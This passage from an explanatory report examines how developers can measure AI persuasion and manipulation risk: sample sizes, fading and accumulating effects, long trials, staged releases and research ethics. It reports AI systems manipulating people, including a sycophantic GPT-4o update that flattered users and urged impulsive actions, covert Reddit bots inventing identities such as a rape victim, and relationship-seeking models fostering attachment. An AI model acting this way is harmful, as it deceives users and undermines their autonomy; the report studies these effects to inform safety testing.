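An average can also hide a few people on whom the model has an enormous effect. Suppose that a conversation moves 1% of people by 50 points and has no effect on anyone else. The average shift is 0.01 × 50, or half a point. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the usual formula gives:

n = 9,800 / 0.5² = 39,200 people in each group

The two groups together would need slightly more people than the 76,977 who took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. If participants also gave a rating before the conversation, and it had a correlation of 0.8 with their final one, each group would need about 14,000 people, which is still far more than developers have used. Yet if 10 million people discussed the subject with the model, it would greatly change the views of 100,000 of them.

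An average can hide a campaign's effects on some groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* describes a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but affected particular subgroups. Nobody has shown that AI persuasion follows this pattern.

A developer can look for such a minority with fewer participants by counting large changes instead of comparing averages. An experiment can compare how often large changes occur in the two groups, though it cannot identify which individuals the model affected, because nobody can both talk to the model and not talk to it. Suppose that 3% of the control group shift by more than 40 points because they answer carelessly or reconsider. The model would raise this to almost 4%, and detecting the difference would take about 5,600 people per group, a seventh of the number needed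 to detect the change in the average.

Recruiting people who are more likely to be susceptible would help even more. If 20% of participants were susceptible instead of 1%, the average shift would be 10 points, and 98 people per group would be enough to detect it. But the developer would have to know who was susceptible, and testing manipulation on people because they are vulnerable is hard to justify. Searching the data afterwards for a susceptible subgroup risks a false positive. If the model has no effect on any of 20 subgroups, one on average will still show a significant result at the 5% level, so the developer should choose the subgroups in advance or confirm the result with new participants.

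### Average, worst case or named contexts

A developer that tests several audiences and subjects has to decide which result to compare with its threshold. The average is the most stable, but it can hide a subject on which the model is dangerously persuasive. In the DeepMind studies, the manipulative model's lead in getting people to switch sides averaged 19 percentage points across the three subjects. If the threshold were 25 points, the model would pass on the average but fail on finance, where its lead was 30. The average also depends on which subjects the developer chooses, so adding a few on which people rarely change their minds would lower it without making the model safer.

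Using the worst result avoids this but produces false alarms. Suppose a model's true effect on opinion is 8 points in each of ten contexts, the limit is 10 points and every experiment has a standard error of 2 points. The chance that at least one result exceeds the limit is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%. The rule would also give developers a reason to test fewer contexts. Repeating the worst experiment with new participants would remove many false alarms, provided the developer decided beforehand to rely on the second result.

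Google's threshold refers to particular high-stakes contexts, which is probably the best basis of the three. The developer can take the contexts from its threat model and set a limit for each based on the harm a given change would cause. A shift of 5 points might matter little for a supplement but a great deal for a vote. Each context needs its own large enough sample. To show that a new model is at most 2 points more persuasive than the old one in all nine combinations of subject and country, a developer would need about 35,000 people. At £3 each, this would cost a little over £100,000, which a leading developer can easily afford.

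A fixed list covers only the dangers that the developer has thought of. Akbulut and colleagues name mental health, companionship and romance among the areas they have not studied. In those areas, a model could talk to the same person every day, so studying a single conversation may reveal little about its influence.

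## Do the effects fade or build up over months?

Researchers can measure how much of one conversation's effect is left when a person votes or pays by surveying the participants in an ordinary experiment again some weeks or months later. To learn what a year of conversations does to that person, they have to keep people talking to a model for weeks. Most studies of AI persuasion do neither, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* recommends research that tracks whether effects persist, strengthen or decay.

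### What remains of a single conversation

The studies that followed up with their participants after about a month found that roughly a third to two-fifths of the effect remained. In their large 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that about a third of the effect Lin and colleagues measured on support for political candidates remained, a drop from 2 or 3 points to 1 point or less. In the tuition-fee experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, about 38% of the effect remained after five weeks for both the chatbot and the video.

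OpenAI's own tests included a follow-up and gave a less worrying result. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company had more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race listen to political audio clips or talk to the model, and asked about their party preferences. A week later, the effect of the AI conversations was 0.8% and that of the AI clips was slightly negative. OpenAI then played participants clips that argued for the other side, to undo any remaining influence, so surveying them again a month later could not have shown whether the original effect lasted.

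The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI models and expert human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people who had discussed British policy questions five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is small enough to be due to chance. The AI had also raised donations to Save the Children, but when the researchers gave those participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

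The effects may fade more slowly for conspiracy beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with believers, using evidence that answered each person's own reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. A correction to the data in September 2026 did not change this conclusion. Only the first of the two experiments included follow-ups, so the evidence on persistence comes from at most 748 people. A believer who has learned that a key piece of evidence is false may have little reason to change back, whereas someone with a new opinion on taxes will soon hear the opposite view again.

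How long effects last can also vary within one topic, such as morality. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot's influence on moral judgments lasted at least two weeks. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compares a model that argued for strict moral rules with one that argued for judging actions by their consequences. After two weeks, the model that argued for strict rules had lost part of its effect, but the other had not.

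For political opinions, the effect seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly. If a 12.9-point shift lost 60% of what remained each month, it would shrink to about a thousandth of a point after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still measured 1.9 points. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments. Still, it suggests that a developer cannot predict the long-term effect from a one-month follow-up by assuming a constant rate of decay.

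Every follow-up survey also loses participants. Of the 4,055 participants in the policy experiments, 2,782 answered the later survey, a loss of 31%. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses a trial of conversations about misconceptions in psychology, in which 311 of 375 people completed every survey over two months, a loss of 17%. Such losses bias the results most when the conversation itself influences who stays, as with people who quit during an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues found similar return rates after AI and human conversations, and the AI's lead remained after they adjusted for differences in who returned. Even if the effect had vanished completely in everyone who didn't return, the average would be 1.3 points instead of 1.9.

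Follow-ups are a poor way to compare two models. Suppose one model moves people 2 points more than another, and both effects fade at the same rate. If 40% of each effect remains after a month and 14% after ten months, the difference shrinks to 0.8 points and then to 0.28. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting the difference takes 2,450 people per model on the first day, about 15,300 after a month and 125,000 after ten months, before allowing for dropouts.

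If the share of an effect that survives depends much more on the subject than on the persuader, a developer can measure it once, with an older model, and apply it to a new model's immediate effect. The one-month results give this assumption some support, because the share was between a third and 42% across different models, different countries and even a video. At ten months, 14% of the AI's effect and 5% of the human persuaders' effect remained, but both estimates are too uncertain to show a real difference.

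### How repeated conversations could add up

Suppose that a person talks to a persuasive model once a month, that every conversation moves them 10 points, and that a share *r* of the total shift survives until the next conversation. Right after conversation number *n*, the total is:

total = 10 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = 10 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As the conversations go on, the total approaches 10 / (1 − r).

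| Conversations so far | Total shift if 40% survives each month | Total shift if 80% survives each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 14 | 18 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 16.6 | 36.9 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 46.6 |
| Limit | 16.7 | 50 |

At 40% survival, the total has nearly levelled off after three months, while at 80% it is still rising after a year. A one-session study would measure 10 points in both cases, however many people took part, because the cases differ only in what happens afterwards. If a developer considered a total shift of 20 points dangerous, the model would never reach that threshold in the first case but would pass it at the third conversation in the second. The date of the decision also matters, because just before the next conversation the long-run total would be down to 6.7 points in the first case and 40 in the second.

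The example assumes that each conversation has the same effect. The effect could shrink if the model runs out of new arguments, if the listener's opinion has little room left to shift, or if the listener catches the model in a mistake, as seems to have happened to Claude in the quiz experiment. If each conversation had half the effect of the one before, the total at 80% survival would peak at 13 points after the second conversation and then decline. The effect could also grow if people came to trust a model after months of finding it useful.

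The other assumption is that shifts fade at a constant rate, and the ten-month follow-up is evidence against it. Suppose instead that 14% of each shift never fades and the rest fades fast enough to leave 40% of the whole shift after a month. Twelve monthly conversations would then add up to about 29 points instead of 17, and the total would keep rising by 1.4 points a month. Nobody knows whether the part that survives ten months is permanent. If it is, an effect that looks harmless after one conversation could matter more in the long run than the larger part that fades.

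### Trials that lasted for weeks

Only a trial with repeated conversations can test these assumptions, and few such trials have measured persuasion. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations that 770 Italian adults each had with a model once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed one subject, such as climate change, with the same model throughout. Participants who were strongly convinced of their position at the start mostly remained so, although they often reported that the conversations had changed their opinion somewhat. People with more trust in language models reported more change.

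This is weak evidence against a build-up, because the models were not instructed to persuade anyone. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software instructed them to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments and to keep their replies to about 100 words. The trial had no control group without conversations, and only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four weeks. This design is too weak to justify the word "only" in the first paper's title.

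Kalla's eight-week trial of hidden persuasion is a better test. It also found little sign that the effects build up, but many participants may have had few persuasive conversations whose effects could accumulate.

The other long trials measured loneliness, attachment and well-being, which matter here because manipulation can work through emotional reliance. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Everyone used the chatbot, so the trial could not compare using one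 with not using one.

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed it. In the other, 1,506 people talked to the model once and answered more questions a month later, and 87% completed it.

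After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had made people sadder about parting from the model and more interested in future AI companionship, each by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that interest a month later. The relationship-seeking versions also made people more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, by 4.9 points after a month of conversations but by a negligible 0.9 after one. A test with one session would have missed this change. The model encouraged the belief by displaying emotion and claiming lived experience, and did not need to argue for it. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the long or the short trial, so comparisons between the trials are less certain than those within each.

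The same trial found no effect on psychological health. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health, with confidence intervals that exclude differences much larger than 0.1. Again, these figures compare one kind of chatbot with another.

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a French trial that asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. More than 12,000 adults took part, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In the group asked to have daily conversations, loneliness and depressive feelings increased, life satisfaction fell, and people ate dinner alone more often.

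*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. The two results are compatible, because a trial with about 90 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, while one with 6,000 per group can detect 0.05. A trial of repeated persuasion would also need groups of that larger size to detect such a small effect.

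People's impressions of a chatbot may depend more on how often they use it than on whether it has a memory. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The model had either their earlier conversations, their answers to a personal questionnaire, or no information about them. Repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than personalisation did. Five days is too short to show what months of stored conversations could do.

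### Why long trials clash with release schedules

A developer could fit a four-week trial into its release preparations, but hardly a six-month one. Google announced Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the following February. A six-month trial starting on Gemini 3 Pro's release day would have ended in May 2026, three months after its successor appeared. If Google had waited for the result, it would have released an outdated model. The academic studies have the same problem. Hackenburg and colleagues began their conversations in October 2025 and finished the follow-up in September 2026, and their models included GPT-4o, which was over a year old at the start.

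An old trial is still useful if its results carry over to new models. That may be a reasonable assumption about how much of a single change in opinion lasts, but it is riskier for effects that build up over months. Kirk and colleagues varied only how eagerly a model sought a relationship, and this changed how attached people became. A trial of one model could therefore be misleading about a warmer successor, even if the two were equally persuasive in a single conversation.

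Developers could instead run a permanent trial whose participants move to each new model when it comes out, as customers do. After a year, comparing the participants with a control group would show how the developer's products had affected them. The developer could not tell which model was responsible, so it could not use the trial to decide whether to release any one of them, but it could learn whether the limit it uses for single conversations is too high or too low.

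### What a developer can observe after release

Observing real users avoids artificial conditions and can be fast. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One likely cause was a new training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

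OpenAI's automated evaluations before the release had looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which randomly gives people one version or the other, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy before deployment and went ahead with the release.

The A/B test was a randomised experiment on real users, but it measured whether people liked the model in their first conversations, which is a poor guide to how it affects them later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users at first found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging by 11 points, but the lead had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a similar downside that appeared over three weeks in people's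 relationships with one another.

OpenAI's account does not estimate how many users changed a belief or did something rash because of the update. Users noticed the problem because the flattery was obvious, and many posted examples. If a model moved everyone's opinion by 1 point, users would have no such obvious examples to post, and a developer that relied on complaints would probably never find out.

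Developers also study conversations in bulk. OpenAI's researchers used automated tools to analyse almost 40 million ChatGPT conversations, The Star's *Generative AI* (2025) reported. According to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, they also examined about 3 million voice conversations by 6,000 heavy users over three months and surveyed about 4,000 people. Signs of emotional attachment were rare and concentrated in a small group of users. An experiment with a few hundred volunteers might have included very few of them.

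Anthropic came closer to measuring manipulation in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The study used a language model to find conversations that might distort users' view of reality, replace their own values or lead them to actions they would not otherwise take. The model found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rate rose over the period studied, and users rated these conversations higher than others, which is another reason to distrust approval as a measure of safety.

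Transcripts have the same weakness as the automatic detectors that Shen and colleagues tested. They record what the model wrote and what the user answered, but seldom what the user believed a month later. They also have no control group, so a rising rate might mean that models have become more manipulative, that more troubled people have started using them, or that users have begun asking about more personal matters.

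Self-selection makes comparisons between heavy and light users hard to interpret. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the randomly assigned conditions had no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, according to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026). Heavy use may cause loneliness, or lonely people may use chatbots more. A 12-month study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, found some evidence for both. More chatbot use predicted more loneliness, measured with a single question, and people who scored lower on a broader measure of social connection later used chatbots more. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 answered all four surveys, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*.

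Dropout is even higher among people who already use a companion app. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, was associated with lower well-being a year later. But only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing people, but this helps only to the extent that their assumptions about those people are right.

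Outside researchers can check little of this because the companies hold the data. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people hand over personal decisions to AI, using 68,000 prompts from public collections and 140,000 donated by 52 volunteers. They found that the practice had increased between 2023 and 2026 and that people were often unaware that they did it. But 52 volunteers are far too few to find a rare pattern of manipulation. Releasing the data would also be risky because conversations contain private information. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts partly because someone could use records of successful persuasion to train a more persuasive model.

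Reports on influence operations that a company has disrupted also provide evidence after the fact, but they cover only the operations that somebody caught.

### Releasing a model to a random group first

Researchers can run a randomised comparison on a deployed system without the developer's help, by asking some users to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a trial in which 625 ChatGPT users gave it up for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell more among people who had had an account for longer, while the time they normally spent with AI each day made no difference. This is consistent with effects that build up over months, but the evidence is only suggestive, because the trial did not randomise account age and people who joined ChatGPT early may differ in other ways. A similar trial could test whether users' political opinions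 drift back when they stop using the chatbot.

A developer could learn much more from a staged release. It would give the new model to a random 1% of users and keep another 1% on the old one. After one month and again after three, it would ask both groups the same questions about their views, their trust in the model and perhaps actions such as voting or moving savings. If the groups differed by less than a limit set in advance, the developer would release the model to more people. Otherwise, it would withdraw or change the model. Because people would be using the model normally, the comparison would include real users, the topics they choose and the cumulative effect of many conversations.

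A large company has enough users to make this comparison. Detecting a 1-point difference would again take up to about 39,000 answers per group. If only one user in twenty answers the survey, each group needs about 780,000 users, which is less than 1% of the users of an app with 100 million. The people who answer may not be typical. Users with the new model may also repeat its arguments to friends who have the old one, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

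A staged release also limits the harm while the developer is learning. The invented app that caused 500,000 extra harmful actions would cause about 5,000 if only 1% of its users had the new model. This works when harm grows with the size of the audience and the company can stop it by withdrawing the model. It offers less protection against a model persuading one bank official or one safety engineer, because that person might be in the first 1%.

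The developer could detect gradual gains across several releases by keeping a small group on the same old model for a year or more, if enough people agreed to use an outdated product for that long.

A staged release cannot measure deliberate misuse either. A propagandist who instructs the model to be as persuasive as possible would not be typical of a random 1% of users, and the propagandist's targets might not use the app. The developer would still need to estimate that risk through experiments in which the model is told to persuade. If anyone can download the model, the developer also cannot keep a comparison group from using it or withdraw it if the results are bad.

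## How far may an experiment go in manipulating people?

A staged release is an experiment on customers, most of whom never agreed to be research subjects. In 2014, Facebook caused an outcry with a study that covertly altered thousands of users' news feeds to see how this affected their moods. It later admitted that it had gone about the study in the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. Tests of manipulation are also limited because a capability threshold concerns severe harm, and no researcher may cause severe harm to find out whether a model could do so.

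### The rules for research on people

The usual starting point in research ethics is the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979. It sets out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Read the Belmont Report*).

Respect for persons means that people decide for themselves whether to take part in a study, so they need to know its purpose and risks. But people who are told that a chatbot will try to talk them into a bad investment will be on guard. For studies that full disclosure would make impossible, the commission allowed researchers to withhold some information if the hidden risks are no more than minimal and there is a plan for debriefing, which means telling participants afterwards what really happened. A researcher may therefore hide a chatbot's aim but not a serious danger. The commission also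 wanted participants to get truthful answers to direct questions about the research. But a suspicious participant may ask the chatbot itself, and a model with a hidden aim may well lie.

Beneficence requires researchers to keep risks as low as the study allows and to justify those that remain. Knowledge that protects society counts as a benefit, but risks to participants carry special weight. If a study could seriously harm participants, the commission expected a review committee to look for a likely benefit to them. A dangerous new drug may help the patients who test it, but people who lost their savings to a chatbot in a persuasion study would not benefit from the loss.

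Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research. The commission warned against choosing people simply because they are easy to manipulate, "rather than for reasons directly related to the problem being studied". In a manipulation study, susceptibility is the problem being studied, so this wording does not rule out research on lonely or confused people. But researchers would have to show why they needed such participants and could expose them to only very little risk, so the people a model may affect most are the hardest to test.

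Ethics committees apply these principles to particular studies. US regulations require their approval mainly for federally funded research, so a company that funds tests of its own model may not be legally required to seek it.

### Invented funds and a compulsory quiz

An internal Google DeepMind committee, chaired by independent academics, supervised the nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in an experiment is not defensible, so they measured small, apparent harms using fictitious charities, funds and supplements.

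In the finance studies, participants believed they were trying out a new investment platform. After choosing a strategy, they could stake a bonus of £1, $1 or ₹180 on it. The researchers told them that a replay of past market data would double, preserve or halve the money, but there was no replay. In the policy studies, participants could give up some or all of a bonus of £3, $3 or ₹180 for a charity. At the end, everyone watched a video and read an explanation, then had to take a quiz to check their understanding.

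Using an invented fund keeps the risk very low, but it also affects what the studies measure. Participants had no experience of the fund and no friend who had lost money in it, so the model had fewer doubts to overcome. They also had to stay in their browser window, because a search would have revealed that the fund was invented, whereas a real investor could look up a fund. Both probably make people easier to persuade. But the model could not exploit a real debt or illness over several weeks, as a fraudster might. It is unclear which bias is larger.

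Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of real harm limits their results. According to King, Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically when more is at stake, such as in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be more susceptible.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, the Reddit forum on which OpenAI's ChangeMyView test is based, without telling its users, its moderators or Reddit. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) quotes their defence, in which they argued that experiments with consent cannot show how people behave when they do not suspect that anyone is trying to persuade them.

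The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three kinds of reply, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. Generic replies used only the post. For personalised replies, a language model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned a delta, the forum's award for changing someone's mind. For each post, the system produced 16 candidate replies, a model picked the best, and a researcher checked it for harmful content.

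Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than 99% of the forum's users. In OpenAI's offline test, where bystanders graded the arguments, no model had scored above the 90th percentile. The gap shows how much a result can depend on who judges the arguments. It does not show that models had improved, because the two percentiles measure different things.

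A serious weakness in the draft's numbers is that the researchers discarded more than half of the 1,061 posts the AI accounts replied to, because the posters later deleted them. That left 478. Even if none of the deleted posts had led to a delta, the average success rate would be about 7%, still more than twice the human rate. But the human comments were not part of the random assignment, and the people who wrote them may not have tried as hard. The AI accounts could also invent a life story to suit the argument. This makes the test more realistic, since a propagandist would do the same, but it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the models' arguments and how much from the lies.

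Some of the lies were serious. *META*, the forum moderators' April 2025 disclosure of the experiment (CMV Mod Team, 2025), reported that accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The ethics committee had approved arguments about values, but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers also falsely told the user-profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

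The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Others feared that people might stop debating on the forum if they could not tell who was human. The Belmont Report offers little guidance on this kind of harm, because the commission that wrote it expressly declined to set a policy on social experiments.

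The university first told the moderators that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that the risks were minimal and suppressing the paper would be disproportionate. Its ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and obey the forum's rules. After the outcry, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The university promised stricter reviews and, according to Swissinfo, said the lead researcher had left before the experiment began.

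The moderators argued that the experiment had been unnecessary, since OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum. That comparison is weak, because OpenAI's test relied on bystanders. But the secret experiment did not come close to testing for severe harm. The forum's users had asked for counterarguments, and they risked nothing by awarding a delta. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the researchers said in their defense that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. They broke the rules on consent without finding out whether a model could talk people into something dangerous.

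The researchers started with 34 accounts, and within two weeks Reddit had hidden the posts of 21. This accidental finding may be their most useful one for a threat model. An experiment in which participants open a chat window and wait for the model cannot measure this kind of obstacle.

### Teaching people something false and then correcting it

Researchers can also argue for harmful claims openly, provided they undo the damage. Costello and colleagues did this in their work on conspiracy theories. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that information in the study might be inaccurate. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the model then argued for or against it. An ethics committee at MIT judged the studies exempt from full review.

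Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then received a two-stage correction. They first read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood this. Then they talked to a second model, which was given the whole conversation and rebutted each false claim. The table shows changes in belief, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, in two of the studies. The columns do not add up exactly because the researchers calculated them in slightly different ways.

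| Model that argued for the theory | Change after the conversation | Change after the correction | Final belief compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | +13.6 | −19.2 | −5.8 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −15.4 | −3.2 |

On average, participants believed the theory less when they left than when they arrived. Research ethics therefore allows a fairly strong test of whether a model can spread false beliefs, even when the model has had its safeguards removed and has permission to invent evidence.

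But the researchers measured the correction's effect immediately, when participants had just learned that the AI had probably misled them and may have felt they should disown the theory. Some people may have kept the false belief even though average belief fell. In an exploratory analysis, arguing for one theory also raised belief in others, and the researchers did not report whether the correction reversed this. Corrections are harder for political opinions, where there may be no false claim to rebut and the researcher can only present the other side.

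Undoing the persuasion also conflicts with long follow-ups, as in OpenAI's study of political audio. To learn whether a false belief lasts for six months, researchers would have to leave people deceived for that long. Costello and colleagues could not fully study real actions because they did not want people to spread conspiracy theories online, so they asked for mock social media posts.

### Harmless persuasion as a proxy

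A developer can avoid much of this by having the model argue for something true or harmless. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes conversations about whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest between models and human persuaders in which the action they encouraged was a donation to Save the Children. Such tests can support a capability threshold only if models are as good at harmful persuasion as at harmless persuasion, or at least rank in the same order on both.

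Costello and colleagues provide a rare check because they had the same models argue both for and against a theory. GPT-4o without its safeguards had similar average effects in both directions, raising belief by 13.6 points when arguing for a theory and lowering it by 12.1 when arguing against one. But the ranking of three newer models reversed between the two directions.

| Model | Increase in belief when it argued for the theory | Decrease when it argued against |
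|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |

A developer that tested only debunking would conclude that Gemini was the most persuasive of the three models, although it was the least persuasive at promoting conspiracies. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini scored lower on promotion partly because it did not comply in 12% of those conversations. But the gaps between Claude and Gemini on both debunking and promotion are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them.

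The proxy predicted behaviour even less well. After a model argued against a theory, the proportion of participants willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for a theory, that proportion rose by 4 to 9 points, and chance could explain each increase. People may be more careful about what they say in public when they suspect it is false. A test with true claims could therefore greatly overstate how many people a model would recruit to spread false ones.

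### Consent to be misled

Participants can also agree in advance to a study that may mislead them, without being told how. Misinformation researchers, for example, often describe a study as being about news in general and explain its real purpose afterwards. The results apply to real manipulation only if the vague warning doesn't change how people respond and those who agree to take part resemble those who would refuse.

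Telling participants that they are talking to an AI does not always make the model look less persuasive. In Tomaino's studies, everyone talked to a language model, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind. When two models are compared, any effect of this disclosure should largely cancel out.

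Researchers can also study covert persuasion without using an unsuspecting forum. Kalla recruited participants for his eight-week trial of hidden persuasion, so it did not intrude on a community that had never agreed to take part. The limit on risk still applies when participants consent to deception, because someone who agrees to be misled about a chatbot's aim has not agreed to lose a pension.

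### From three dollars to a life's savings

A developer could measure a model's effect when people stand to lose a few dollars, then estimate its effect when they have much more to lose. The estimate depends on how quickly the effect shrinks as the stakes rise. Suppose a model makes people 10 percentage points more likely to hand over $1 and 6 points more likely to hand over $10. With each further tenfold increase in the stake, the effect might fall by another 4 points or by another 40%.

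| Amount at stake | Effect if it falls by 4 points each time | Effect if it falls by 40% each time |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 points | 10 points |
| $10 | 6 | 6 |
| $100 | 2 | 3.6 |
| $1,000 | 0 | 2.2 |
| $10,000 | 0 | 1.3 |

Both assumptions fit the two measurements perfectly. If 10 million people discussed their savings with the model, the first assumption would predict no losses of $10,000, while the second would predict about 130,000, or $1.3 billion in total. That is above the $1 billion that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats as severe for a single incident. A test with stakes of $3 would hardly help to distinguish the assumptions, because their predictions differ by only a quarter of a point at that amount.

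But developers could raise the stakes well beyond $3. They could give each participant $100, let the model try to talk them out of it, and then, at the debriefing, return whatever they had given up. If about a tenth of people would hand over the money, telling the two curves apart at $100 would take around 5,500 people per group and cost about $1.1 million, which a leading developer can afford.

This approach also has limits. The Belmont Report treats an excessive reward as undue influence, since it can tempt people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. A developer could make $100 matter more by recruiting in a poor country, but choosing people because they need the money goes against the report's principle of justice. People may also give up money they have just been given more easily than their own savings, so even a $1,000 test might overstate the danger.

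Measuring some severe harms requires no such extrapolation because they consist of many small harms, a possibility that Akbulut and colleagues also raise. Changing one vote does little harm, and an experiment can come close to the real situation by having a model discuss real candidates with real voters. Shifting the vote among 1,000 people by 3 percentage points would change about 30 votes, and researchers can avoid close races, as OpenAI did. Ethics therefore limits tests of election influence much less than tests of ruinous fraud or of whether a model could persuade an engineer to sabotage a safety system.

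### Harm that nobody caused for research

In a natural experiment, researchers study a difference they didn't create. For instance, if a company released a model in one country a month before releasing it in a similar country, researchers could compare reported fraud in the two. They would have to assume that fraud would otherwise have changed in the same way in both countries, which is doubtful if the company chose the first country because people there were keener on AI.

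Tadepalli's broader argument, which is based on the lack of visible AI persuasion, depends on people noticing when persuasion succeeds. They are more likely to notice it if it produces a landslide than if it causes a one-point shift or a fraud whose victims are too ashamed to report it.

Evidence of harm people have suffered comes too late to stop the release of the model that caused it, but it can improve the tests of later models. If a developer had already measured the model's effect at stakes of $1, $10 and $100, it could compare the losses it predicted from those results with the losses people suffered.

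## Is persuasion harder to measure than the risks that thresholds already cover?

Tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks, like tests of persuasion, stop well short of severe harm, because nobody may release a pathogen or black out a city to test a model. Developers still base release decisions on them. If persuasion tests are no worse, poor measurement is not a reason to treat persuasion differently.

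### Biological weapons

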